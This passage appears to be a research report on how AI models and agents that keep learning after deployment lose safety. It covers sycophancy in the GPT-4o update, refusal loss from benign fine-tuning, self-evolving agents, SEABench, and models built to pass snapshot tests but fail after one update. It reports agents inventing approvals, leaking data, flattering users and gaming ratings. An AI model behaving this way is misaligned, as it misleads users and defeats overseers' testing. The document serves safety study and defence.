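OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of users' positive response and later called that decision wrong. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both measured what users liked.

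After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. OpenAI had been monitoring user feedback, among other signals, so wide use helped expose the fault, which is consistent with Jackson and colleagues' argument. But by then the update had reached a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A model updated every five hours could go through nine updates in two days, and each could train on ratings of a model that was already flattering its users.

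In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up rates one answer, while the harm from flattery may build over many conversations. Composer has a similar limitation, because its users typically respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge the finished result, though such feedback would still miss a flaw that appears months later.

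The inputs had changed as well. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A model that agrees too readily can do more harm when someone asks whether to leave a marriage than when they ask for help with a spreadsheet. So the harm from the update probably depended on both the new weights and the new uses, as in the office example.

### After SpaceX bought Cursor

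These accounts come from the companies themselves. Cursor chose which gains and reward hacks to publish, and OpenAI was explaining a failure that its users had already seen. No outside group appears to have checked Cursor's figures.

It is also unclear whether the Composer loop is still running. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Even before the sale, Cursor's May announcement of Composer 2.5 described training on simulated tasks and did not mention the five-hour cycle. Robinson's talk described a slower process in which user feedback and A/B tests help Cursor design the tests and tasks for the next training run. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) reported that in July Cursor removed its documentation for Composer 1.5, the version that produced the published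 gains.

Cursor kept Composer after the purchase. It says on a help page that it is not retiring the model, and an October code example in Releasebot's copy of the release notes still uses Composer 2.5. The company has since put more emphasis on SpaceX's Grok models and renamed its product Grok Build on November 30. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) covers the new name and a rewritten interface but does not mention training on user responses. Cursor's own account shows that the five-hour cycle was in use in March 2026, but none of the later sources confirms whether Cursor continued it.

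## Experiments that compare updated agents with frozen ones

Cursor's A/B tests compared new versions of Composer with old ones by how users responded to them. Researchers can test safety similarly by giving the same requests to an updated agent and to a copy frozen before the update. In the notation of the office example, they choose a set of requests D and measure F(w₁, D) − F(w₀, D), the change in failures that comes from the update alone. This measurement excludes the effect of any change in what real users ask for.

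### Ordinary training data and refusals

Many of these experiments use requests that a safe model should refuse, such as a request for malicious software. *Benign fine-tuning* is further training on ordinary data, with no harmful content and no intent to weaken safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that it can make a model refuse less often. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through public collections of instructions and helpful answers. Before and after training, each model received 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. These are the shares of replies with the top score:

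| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly within each model because each dataset had its own standing instructions, which the researchers also used in the test. The damage varied by subject, and malware and fraud were among the worst affected in both models. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with learning to refuse. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

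Both models are now old, but newer ones show the effect too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both lost a substantial part of their safety, though less than after training on harmful data. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparatively modest loss from ordinary data in Llama and Qwen models, but a much larger one after training on harmless requests that the model had at first tended to refuse. If the same is true of models that learn during use, an assistant whose managers keep correcting its needless refusals could lose more safety than one that only practises work it already accepted. But all these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the effect in the biggest current systems is unclear.

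Some training on harmless tasks appears not to weaken safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is correct. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful prompts and report that training in mathematics or coding maintained or improved safety. Some of these models were trained on GSM8K, the same problems that weakened refusals in the *RefusalGuard* experiment. The two experiments used different models and training methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that the method made the difference.

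Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a model can answer a prompt along several lines of reasoning, each with its own chance g of earning the reward. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each line by exp(g/β), where β sets the penalty for departing from the original model, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If safe and unsafe lines earn the reward equally often, the share of safe answers stays the same. But suppose β = 1 and the model starts with one safe and one unsafe line, both equally likely. If the unsafe line always earns the reward and the safe line never does, the safe share falls from 50 percent to 1/(1 + 2.72), or about 27 percent.

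The proof treats each prompt separately. Training on mathematics gives no reward for replies to harmful requests, so in the proof those replies don't change. But the proof leaves out churn, in which training on some prompts changes the replies to others, so the case for this kind of training depends on the experiments.

### Models that produce their own training tasks

In the experiments on benign fine-tuning, people assembled the training data, but an agent that learns by itself also influences what it learns from. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several such agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results.

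One of the training methods they examined, Absolute-Zero, needs no outside data. A single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them, while a program runs the code to check the answers. The model earns rewards for tasks it can learn from and for correct solutions. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training:

| Model | Safe replies, HarmBench | Safe replies, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen |
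|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | no result given |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | no result given |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Chance alone could explain a 4.5-point fall on HarmBench, which has only 400 prompts, but it can't plausibly explain the falls on SALAD-Bench, which has about 21,000. The falls were largest on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code, perhaps because these requests most resemble the coding tasks in the training. Even before training, the models gave unsafe replies to about a third of the HarmBench prompts.

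These results conflict with those of Cho and colleagues. Absolute-Zero also rewards answers that a program has checked, and both teams used Qwen2.5 models. The training tasks and harmful prompts differed, which may explain the disagreement, but verifiable rewards evidently don't always preserve refusals.

Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on two of the smaller models and measured their safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

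Another system, SEAgent, operates a computer through its screen and chooses its next training tasks based on its recent failures. On RiOSWorld, a test of risky situations in computer use, its overall rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. The rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent for phishing websites but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 percent for tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out. Judging by the percentages, some categories probably contain only about ten tasks, so the overall rate is more reliable.

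Comparing one model before and after training gives good evidence that the training changed its behaviour, but weaker evidence about what another training run would do. The tests also contain far more harmful requests than an ordinary user would send, so a fall in refusals doesn't directly show how many harmful incidents would occur.

### Memory, tools and workflows

An agent can also refuse less while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues let SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a set of real software problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies that had worked. They then gave it the requests for malicious code with those summaries in its context window. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 percent without the summaries to 54.4 percent with them, and the share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

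The experiment compared agents with and without memory, so it doesn't show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long text about coding would have done the same. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9 percent. Part of the loss therefore came from how the agent used the text.

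In a separate experiment, they wrote histories of past cases for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In these histories, a simple habit had earned good ratings, but the test request called for something else. For example, a medical agent with a record of successfully calming patients reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Across 40 cases, seven leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made choices like this 71.8 percent of the time on average. Without the histories, none of them did. The experiment shows that models will follow a misleading record, but because the researchers wrote the records themselves, it doesn't show how often an agent would produce one on its own.

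A customer-service agent did so in a longer simulation of 100 rounds with simulated customers. The researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A tester would have had some warning from the gradual decline of the self-trained models, but none from testing this agent at round 50.

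Shao and colleagues did not include a frozen agent for comparison in their experiments on tools. They gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which the agent could write a tool for a harmless job and reuse it on a riskier one. For example, a program that unpacks archives is harmless until someone gives it an archive whose file names make it overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. On average, 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended in unsafe behaviour. (The figure in the paper's introduction is "over 76%", but in the results 76 percent is the highest rate for any single model, GPT-4o.) In some of these cases the tool itself was sound and the agent used it carelessly. The experiment shows that stored tools can be unsafe, but not that storing them made the agent less safe, because an agent that wrote a new program for each task might have made the same mistakes.

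In a related test, the agents had to turn software projects from the internet into tools, including 371 samples in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The most cautious model refused only 7.3 percent of these samples. An instruction to check for safety beforehand raised that to 69 percent, which suggests that the models could recognise many of the dangers but didn't look for them.

The workflow experiment does compare the agent before and after the change. The program AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise the agent's work on coding problems. The initial workflow took a single answer from the model, while the final one made three separate attempts and combined them into one answer. The agent refused 36.3 percent of malicious requests before the search and 5.6 percent after it, although nothing in the new workflow looked dangerous. Shao and colleagues found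 that the combining step could select the more detailed answer even if it was the more harmful one.

If the model refuses on each attempt 36.3 percent of the time, and the workflow ends in refusal only when all three attempts do, this effect could lower the refusal rate to 0.363³, or about 4.8 percent. That is close to the measured figure, but part of the match may be luck, because three attempts by the same model at the same request aren't really independent.

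### Pairing evolved and frozen assistants in SEABench

In September 2026, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, presented a benchmark for what they call *endogenous misalignment*, meaning safety failures that result from an agent's own updates, without an attacker. The agent is a personal assistant to a fictional woman, Alice Chen. It has 89 files of her mail, calendars, bank accounts, health records and other data. Its weights stay fixed, but in each run it may rewrite one of three parts of its software:

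- *Controller files* hold the standing instructions that are always in its context window.
- *Memory* includes what the agent keeps, how it shortens its notes and when it retrieves them.
- *Tools and skills* are reusable procedures, including programs that the agent writes.

Das and colleagues combined each of these with four areas of work and four kinds of harm, which gives 48 sequences of tasks. The areas are personal administration, professional work, computer use, and coordinating appointments and social plans. A *privacy violation* is giving a recipient more information than the task requires. *Contextual boundary collapse* is applying information or a rule in a setting where it doesn't belong. *Hallucination* here means stating something as fact on incomplete evidence, and *guardrail erosion* means acting without the required permission or confirmation.

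Each sequence has five learning tasks followed by five safety tests, for a total of 480 tasks. During the learning tasks, the agent gets up to three attempts, with feedback on whether it completed the work but never on whether it acted safely. The researchers then turn off updates and give each safety test to both the evolved agent and one that has not evolved. Every safety test can be completed safely.

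The benchmark results cover 720 safety tests across Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The evolved agents completed 47.2 percent of the tests, compared with 35.7 percent for the frozen agents. However, the evolved agents failed 316 tests on safety (43.9 percent), while the frozen agents failed none. Kimi K2.5 had the highest failure rate at 60.8 percent, followed by Grok 4.3 at 40.8 percent and GPT 5.6 Luna at 30 percent. Rewriting tools and skills led to failure in 55.8 percent of tests, compared with 38.8 percent for controller files and 37.1 percent for memory. Failure rates varied little by type of harm.

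### How a shortcut became a false approval

One published example begins with a rule that Kimi K2.5 added to its controller file, apparently after preparing administrative paperwork. When something needed approval, the agent was to assume the standard limits on who may approve what, and note where the authority came from. With this rule, the agent can finish a set of documents without stopping to ask who has to sign, and the assumption may usually be right for routine spending.

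In a later test, Alice asked for an email with all the relevant background, telling a vendor coordinator that a record was still waiting for procurement follow-up. The agent prepared a long message claiming that internal approvals were complete and that the finance and legal departments had cleared the matter. It also said the contract was worth $185,000 a year. Because of the rule, the agent reported a missing approval as given, and a supplier who believed the message might have started work on a contract that nobody had approved. The frozen agent handled the same request safely.

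Alice also asked the agent to follow the approach from its earlier paperwork. Several published tests include similar references to earlier lessons. This is realistic, because people ask assistants to do things "the usual way", but it makes the comparison less even. The same request requires less of a frozen agent, which has no earlier lesson to apply.

In some of the tests, the user asks for the action that counts as a failure. In one, Alice wants to tell a friend that she may be late for dinner, and asks the agent to include her insurance numbers and bank details. The Grok agent, which had made a permanent rule to put insurance numbers in all such paperwork, included them. A careful assistant should question that request, but both the request and the agent's rule contributed to the disclosure.

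### Why the failure rates don't describe ordinary use

The frozen agents' perfect record is a result of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They began each sequence with 12 possible safety tests and kept five that the frozen agent had passed. A program then rewrote each test up to five times to find versions that the evolved agent would fail and the frozen one would still pass. This is a good way to find out whether updates can cause failures, but the 43.9 percent is not an estimate of how often failures happen in daily use.

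The researchers also counted failures across all the versions of the tasks that the search produced, including those it rejected. These 3,435 paired attempts give a more balanced picture (the counts in the table follow from their totals):

| | Frozen agent failed | Frozen agent was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved agent failed | 591 | 514 |
| Evolved agent was safe | 242 | 2,088 |

The evolved agents failed 32.2 percent of the time and the frozen ones 24.3 percent, so the gap shrinks from almost 44 percentage points to 8. In 242 cases the evolved agent was safe where the frozen one failed, so some updates may have helped. Das and colleagues report that chance is extremely unlikely to explain the difference. However, many of the tasks are rewrites of one another, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks would. The search also targeted failures by evolved agents,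 so the 8-point gap may be larger than it would be in a random sample of tasks.

The frozen agents completed only about a third of the final tests. An agent that does less has fewer opportunities to disclose a secret or invent an approval, so some of the difference in safety may come from the difference in ability. Comparing only the tests that both agents completed would help separate differences in safety from differences in ability.

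Language models judged all of these results. Kimi K2.5 judged whether each agent had completed its task and acted safely, even when the agent also ran on Kimi K2.5. In a comparison of 70 of its safety judgments with human ones, it caught every failure and wrongly flagged two safe results. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. Das and colleagues report no similar check for the judge that decided whether an earlier update had caused a failure.

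The agents' written reasoning provides some separate evidence about causes. Another model checked 480 records of Kimi K2.5's reasoning for unsupported claims, sensitive details and similar risks. It was not told whether the agent had evolved or how the test had ended. Evolved agents kept an unsupported claim in 69.6 percent of the records, compared with 43.3 percent for frozen agents. A monitor based on such signs caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 percent of harmful outputs after changes to controller files or memory, but only 54.8 percent after changes to tools and skills. A fault in a tool may not show in the reasoning at all. For example, one agent wrote a trip-planning tool that showed booking references unless the caller chose to hide them.

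Even a perfect judge could not tell from these pairs which rule was responsible, because the evolved agent differs from the frozen one in everything it has learned. To test the rule about approvals, researchers would have to delete only that line from the evolved agent's controller file and ask for the vendor email again. Das and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

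## What testing one version shows about the next

In the experiments with updated and frozen agents, researchers learned what an update had done by testing the agent afterwards. A developer would rather know beforehand whether the next version will be safe. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that a *black-box test* of the current version cannot show this, even with unlimited questions. Such a test looks only at a system's outputs for given inputs, not at its weights.

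### Same outputs, different response to training

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x returns its input unchanged both when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 and when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1.

Now train both networks for one step of size 0.01 on the input 1 with the target 0, using half the squared error as the loss. The error is 1, so each weight falls by 0.01 times the other weight:

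| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after the step | (0.99, 0.99) | (9.999, 0) |
| Output for x = 1 after the step | 0.98 | 0 |

The output depends on the product of the weights, which is 1 in both networks. The effect of the step depends mainly on the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 in the first network and 100.01 in the second. A black-box test before the step reveals the product but not the sum of squares.

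In this example the second network has only learned faster, because 0 was the target. With two inputs, a step can also have very different side effects. Let x₁ be 1 if a message requests a file and x₂ be 1 if the sender is an outsider. Two versions of the office assistant both compute x₁ + x₂ as their score for asking a question first, and they ask if the score is above 1.5. The first version computes h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂ and adds them. The second computes h₁ = x₁ + 97x₂ and h₂ = 96x₂ and subtracts h₂ from h₁. One step of size 0.01 trains each version on a colleague's file request, with a target of 0:

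| Request | Both versions before | First version after | Second version after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague wants a file | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Supplier wants a file | 2 | 1.97 | 1.00 |

The step has the same effect on the colleague's request in both versions. But the second version no longer asks before sending a file to a supplier. The step lowered the weight on h₁ from 1 to 0.99. Since h₁ is 98 for a supplier's file request, that change alone lowered the score by 0.98.

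### The two theorems

Bakman and colleagues start from a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), where y is an answer the model must not give to x. A model f with weights θ is *O-aligned* if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. This is alignment at a snapshot. For alignment that survives an update, let V be the update data, L the loss and α the step size. One training step gives the new weights

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

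The model is *V-robust O-aligned* if it stays O-aligned after this step for every α ≥ 0. In the office example, O could contain the supplier's file request paired with sending the file at once, and V would contain the colleague's request.

The first theorem has two parts, and both hold for any non-empty O and V. An O-aligned model need not be V-robust, and no black-box test can certify that it is. The proof rewrites the last layer of a network as two layers, W₂W₁x, and inserts an invertible matrix A between them:

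W₂W₁x = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)x

A and its inverse cancel in the model's outputs but not in its gradients, so the same training step has a different effect. The proof shows that for any forbidden pair (x₀, τ), some choice of A makes the updated model answer x₀ with τ. Even if the original model is robust, there is a non-robust model with identical outputs before the update, so no black-box test can distinguish the two.

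The proof requires the model to make some error on V, since otherwise the step changes nothing. The update data, weighted by those errors, must also overlap with x₀ without having the same direction inside the network. The proof assumes squared error and an update to only the last two layers, though Bakman and colleagues expect the argument to extend to other losses.

The second theorem concerns how many forbidden pairs can stay hidden in a model. An O-aligned model produces none, but according to the summary by Bakman and colleagues, a single step can make it produce any m of them, as long as m ≤ h − 1, where h is the number of hidden units. With 1,000 hidden units, up to 999 pairs could be hidden. The inputs to that layer must also be varied enough, so adding hidden units alone eventually stops raising the number.

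This freedom to rewrite weights extends beyond toy networks. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe the same cancelling matrices in the attention mechanism of transformers, the design behind most language models. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) uses this freedom to speed up training by moving a network to equivalent weights with larger gradients.

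In some designs, networks with the same outputs can differ much less in their weights. Zhao and colleagues report that for one older kind of network, which applies the tanh function between layers, weights that give the same outputs can, under certain conditions, differ only in the order and sign of the hidden units. These differences don't change how a network responds to a plain gradient step, so this kind of fragile twin could not exist under those conditions. The theorem therefore depends on a network having two linear steps in a row, as attention does.

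### Language models that fail after one step

Bakman and colleagues tested whether anyone could build a fragile language model in practice, which the theorems don't show. They trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well at first and badly after a single update. The update used a step size of 0.0001 and 32 ordinary examples from Alpaca, the instruction collection that also weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. As a control, they gave unmodified copies of both models the same update.

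The safety test used harmful instructions from AdvBench, and another model judged whether the replies were safe. The honesty score was the share of trivia questions answered correctly. The privacy test used facts about fictional authors that the models were supposed to have forgotten.

| Model | Safe replies | Correct trivia answers | Forgotten facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unmodified | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0% → 0% |
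| Llama, fragile | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0% → 100% |
| Mistral, unmodified | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 12.5% → 15% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0% → 100% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral gave safer replies than the unmodified one and revealed fewer of the forgotten facts. A firm choosing between the two models by these tests would have picked the fragile one. After the update, the fragile models gave unsafe replies to about half the questions in two other safety sets.

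A drop in correct answers could mean that a model had lost knowledge rather than begun to lie. Bakman and colleagues also show sample answers that change from honest to dishonest, which is more direct evidence of lying. In the privacy experiment, they tested general knowledge separately, and the fragile Llama's scores on real authors and world facts hardly changed.

Other updates also triggered the failure. Different Alpaca examples triggered it in every test, and examples from Dolly, another collection of instructions, triggered it in most tests. Mathematics problems from GSM8K had little effect at this step size. The fragile Llama still gave safe replies 92.3 percent of the time, and the fragile Mistral's rate fell to 85.3 percent, only slightly more than the unmodified model's rate fell.

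However, the mathematics problems were enough to make fragile models built for a step ten times larger harmful. The fragile Llama's average AdvBench score rose from 1.03 to 4.85 on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), while the unmodified model's stayed close to 1. A developer who tried a small update on mathematics and saw no harm could therefore have wrongly concluded that other data or larger steps would also be safe.

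More training on ordinary data repaired only some of the damage. After 200 steps on the original Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama gave safe replies to 18.5 percent of the AdvBench instructions, up from 8.5 percent after one step. With different Alpaca examples, it reached 31.7 percent after 200 steps. Bakman and colleagues treat robustness to one step as a minimum for robustness to longer training. That is reasonable if a developer might release the model after any step, but a model could in principle fail after one step and recover later.

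The researchers also tested the prediction about scale by adding sets of trainable weights of four sizes to Llama-3.2-3B and measuring how many random strings of text the model could hide until after an update. A string counted as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before the update and at least 0.9 after it. The maximum number rose roughly in proportion to the number of trainable weights, as the second theorem predicts. The experiment varied the added weights in one small model, so the lay summary of *Hair-Trigger Alignment* is extrapolating when it concludes that larger models can hide more. Random strings are also only a stand-in for harmful behaviour.

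Unlike the twins in the proof, the fragile language models do not give exactly the same outputs as the originals, so a broad enough test might tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds such a model could prepare it for any known test. Their models also passed several tests whose questions were not in the training data. The risk is most immediate for a firm that downloads a model from a source it doesn't trust and then trains it on its own data. Bakman and colleagues cite Gloaguen and others (2026), who studied similar models as a form of attack.

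### Whether ordinary training produces fragile models

The theorems prove that fragile models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Bakman and colleagues leave this question open and suggest that milder forms of fragility may occur naturally. In their experiments, one step barely changed the unmodified models, which is some evidence against the extreme form.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that training would reach weights like (10, 0.1). Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that, for a large class of networks, training in infinitely small steps never changes the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers. In the two-weight network, this difference is w₁² − w₂², which is 0 for (1, 1) and 99.99 for (10, 0.1). It is near 0 when both weights start small, so training from there would end near (1, 1).

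Real training steps have a finite size. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues analyse the same two-weight problem in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) and find that small steps roughly preserve the difference, while large enough steps shrink it to zero. Both results make lopsided weights less likely, but they come from much simpler systems than a language model. They also provide little evidence about fragile models that don't rely on lopsided weights.

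In a related post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses models that drift away from alignment. Developers would notice and correct a visible change, so a model would have to drift into hidden misalignment, which is also a very specific state. By the same reasoning, models that behave well now and badly after an update should be rare unless something in training favours that combination. Testing snapshots doesn't make them any rarer, though, because fragile and robust models both pass.

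Milder fragility is common, as the results on benign fine-tuning show. In another example, *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that training on the Alpaca dataset raised the success rate of attacks on a guard model, which screens requests for harmful content, from 9.2 to 17.1 percent. A developer would want to know about this increase, but it is much less severe than the near-total failures of the deliberately fragile models.

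The definition of robustness is also very strict, because it covers every step size. With a step size of 1, the balanced network (1, 1) also reaches an output of 0. If 0 is the forbidden answer, neither network is robust, although one fails at a step size a hundred times smaller than the other does.

A more practical definition would cover only the step sizes a developer might use. Black-box testing would still be insufficient, because the proof gives a way to build a twin that fails at any given step size. But smaller steps may require more extreme weights. For example, the two-weight network needs weights of (100, 0.01) to reach 0 in one step of size 0.0001. In the language-model experiments, the researchers could not build a model that passed the tests before an update with step size 0.00001 and failed them after it.

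### What a snapshot test still supports

A snapshot test gives evidence about the version tested, on inputs like those in the test. Even for that version, the evidence is usually too weak to establish O-alignment, which requires checking every forbidden pair. If 1,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. An assistant that handles 200 requests a day could still fail up to about four times a week.

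The result can also support a limited forecast if the updates are small and the developer has measured the effects of earlier ones. For example, if none of the last 20 updates raised the failure rate by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the current version fails on 1 percent of requests, the rate should be at most 1.5 percent after five more updates of the same kind. At five updates a day, that upper limit reaches 2 percent after two days, so the original result soon loses much of its value. Measuring such small changes takes a large test. With 1,000 requests and a failure rate of 1 percent, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the change the developer is trying to detect.

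"Small" here must mean a small change in behaviour. The step from (10, 0.1) to (9.999, 0) changed each weight by at most 0.1 but reduced the output from 1 to 0. The forecast also depends on the next update resembling the earlier ones, which did not happen with Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent.

Bakman and colleagues limit their conclusion to black-box tests run before an update. A developer can still inspect the weights, study the update method, or test the model after the update. In the two small examples, anyone who could see the weights would notice that some were far larger than the outputs required. Finding a hidden weakness among billions of weights is much harder, and Bakman and colleagues call for new methods to do it. A black-box test after the update still works because it measures the new version directly. But the theorem applies again to the next update, which is one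 argument for trajectory evaluation.

If an agent learns only through notes, a tester with access to the memory file could add a note that the agent might write next month and see how the agent responds. The theorem doesn't rule out this test, because nothing about the update is hidden in the weights. In practice, though, there are far too many possible notes to try them all.

Black-box results can also cover later versions if the developer restricts what those versions may be. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies an auditor who measures whether a model treats two groups equally. For example, if a bank's model approves 40 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the gap is five percentage points. The bank tells the auditor which models it may switch to, and the auditor finds the ones that would keep the gap the same.

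This does not contradict the hair-trigger theorem, because Ajarra and Basu define the permitted updates by the new models' predictions, whereas Bakman and colleagues define an update as a training step on weights the tester cannot see. The bank's promise also limits how it can change its model. Ajarra and Basu criticise an earlier method by Yan and Zhang (2022) for restricting updates too much. It required the owner to keep the model's answers to the audit questions unchanged, and there were enough questions to determine nearly the whole model, so the owner could hardly update it.

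## Methods that limit what an update can change

The simplest way to preserve a tested system is to freeze its weights and its memory. In the office example, w₁ then equals w₀, and no failure can come from an update, but the inputs can still change. The January assistant failed on 3 percent of supplier mail without having learned anything, and a tax rule that takes effect in March would make some of its answers wrong.

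Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a reinforcement learning agent should never stop learning after release if it still receives a reliable reward and its environment is too complex for any fixed policy within its reach to be the best. They give four sources of change:

- The agent's own actions alter what it meets next, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes.
- The environment changes for outside reasons, such as seasons, worn hardware or new regulations.
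- The people in charge change the goals or the safety rules.
- Situations arise that no finite training phase contained.

Behdin and colleagues discuss the system Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers with riders. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. The system learned from the results as it ran and brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year. They accept that some programs can stop learning, such as one that has provably solved checkers.

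They also answer the objection that a frozen policy is safer because developers can test it thoroughly. They reply that a frozen policy either gets worse or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. This is a good argument against never updating, but a weaker one against freezing the policy and retraining it at intervals, which gives developers time to test it. The reward may also measure only how well the agent does its job, as Composer's did, so developers may learn little from it about which rules the agent breaks on the way. Several methods are designed to keep the benefits of learning while protecting chosen behaviour.

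### Replaying old safety examples

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into the new training. The office firm could store some supplier requests that call for a question and train on them alongside this week's mail.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the loss of safety as a case of catastrophic forgetting and compared six methods for reducing it. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film reviews or Python code.

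The method they recommend is Dark Experience Replay (DER). It stores old prompts x together with z, the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word before converting them into probabilities. New training minimises

loss on the new task + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the current model's scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the safe model scored refusing at 4 and complying at 1, which makes a refusal 95 percent likely. If training moves the scores to 3 and 2, the model still refuses 73 percent of the time, but the penalty is already 1² + 1² = 2. Training therefore pushes back before refusal stops being the likelier answer.

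The next table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded in three safety tests after training on harmless data:

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning (replay with an unlearning step) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A-GEM (gradient projection) | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
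| Learning without Forgetting (penalty on internal activity) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation (penalty on weights) | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| MagMax (merging of two models) | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

DER lowered performance on the new tasks by one to three percentage points. Refresh Learning was slightly safer but lowered performance on film reviews by eight points.

When Alssum and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the new data with harmful examples, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning complied with 77 to 87 percent of harmful requests, while those trained with DER complied with 2 to 6 percent. With 30 percent harmful data in the mathematics task, DER's rate was still 4.8 percent. The rate for Learning without Forgetting jumped to 55.6 percent once the harmful share reached 20 percent. Its published rates at 10 percent are identical to those for harmless data on all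 three tasks. That would be an odd coincidence, so those figures need checking.

DER's main side effect was needless refusal. After training on the partly harmful data, the DER models refused 9 to 16 percent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with about 1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The method needed few stored examples. Cutting them from 250 to 50 in the mathematics task raised the rate of successful attacks only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent. DER also worked on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B.

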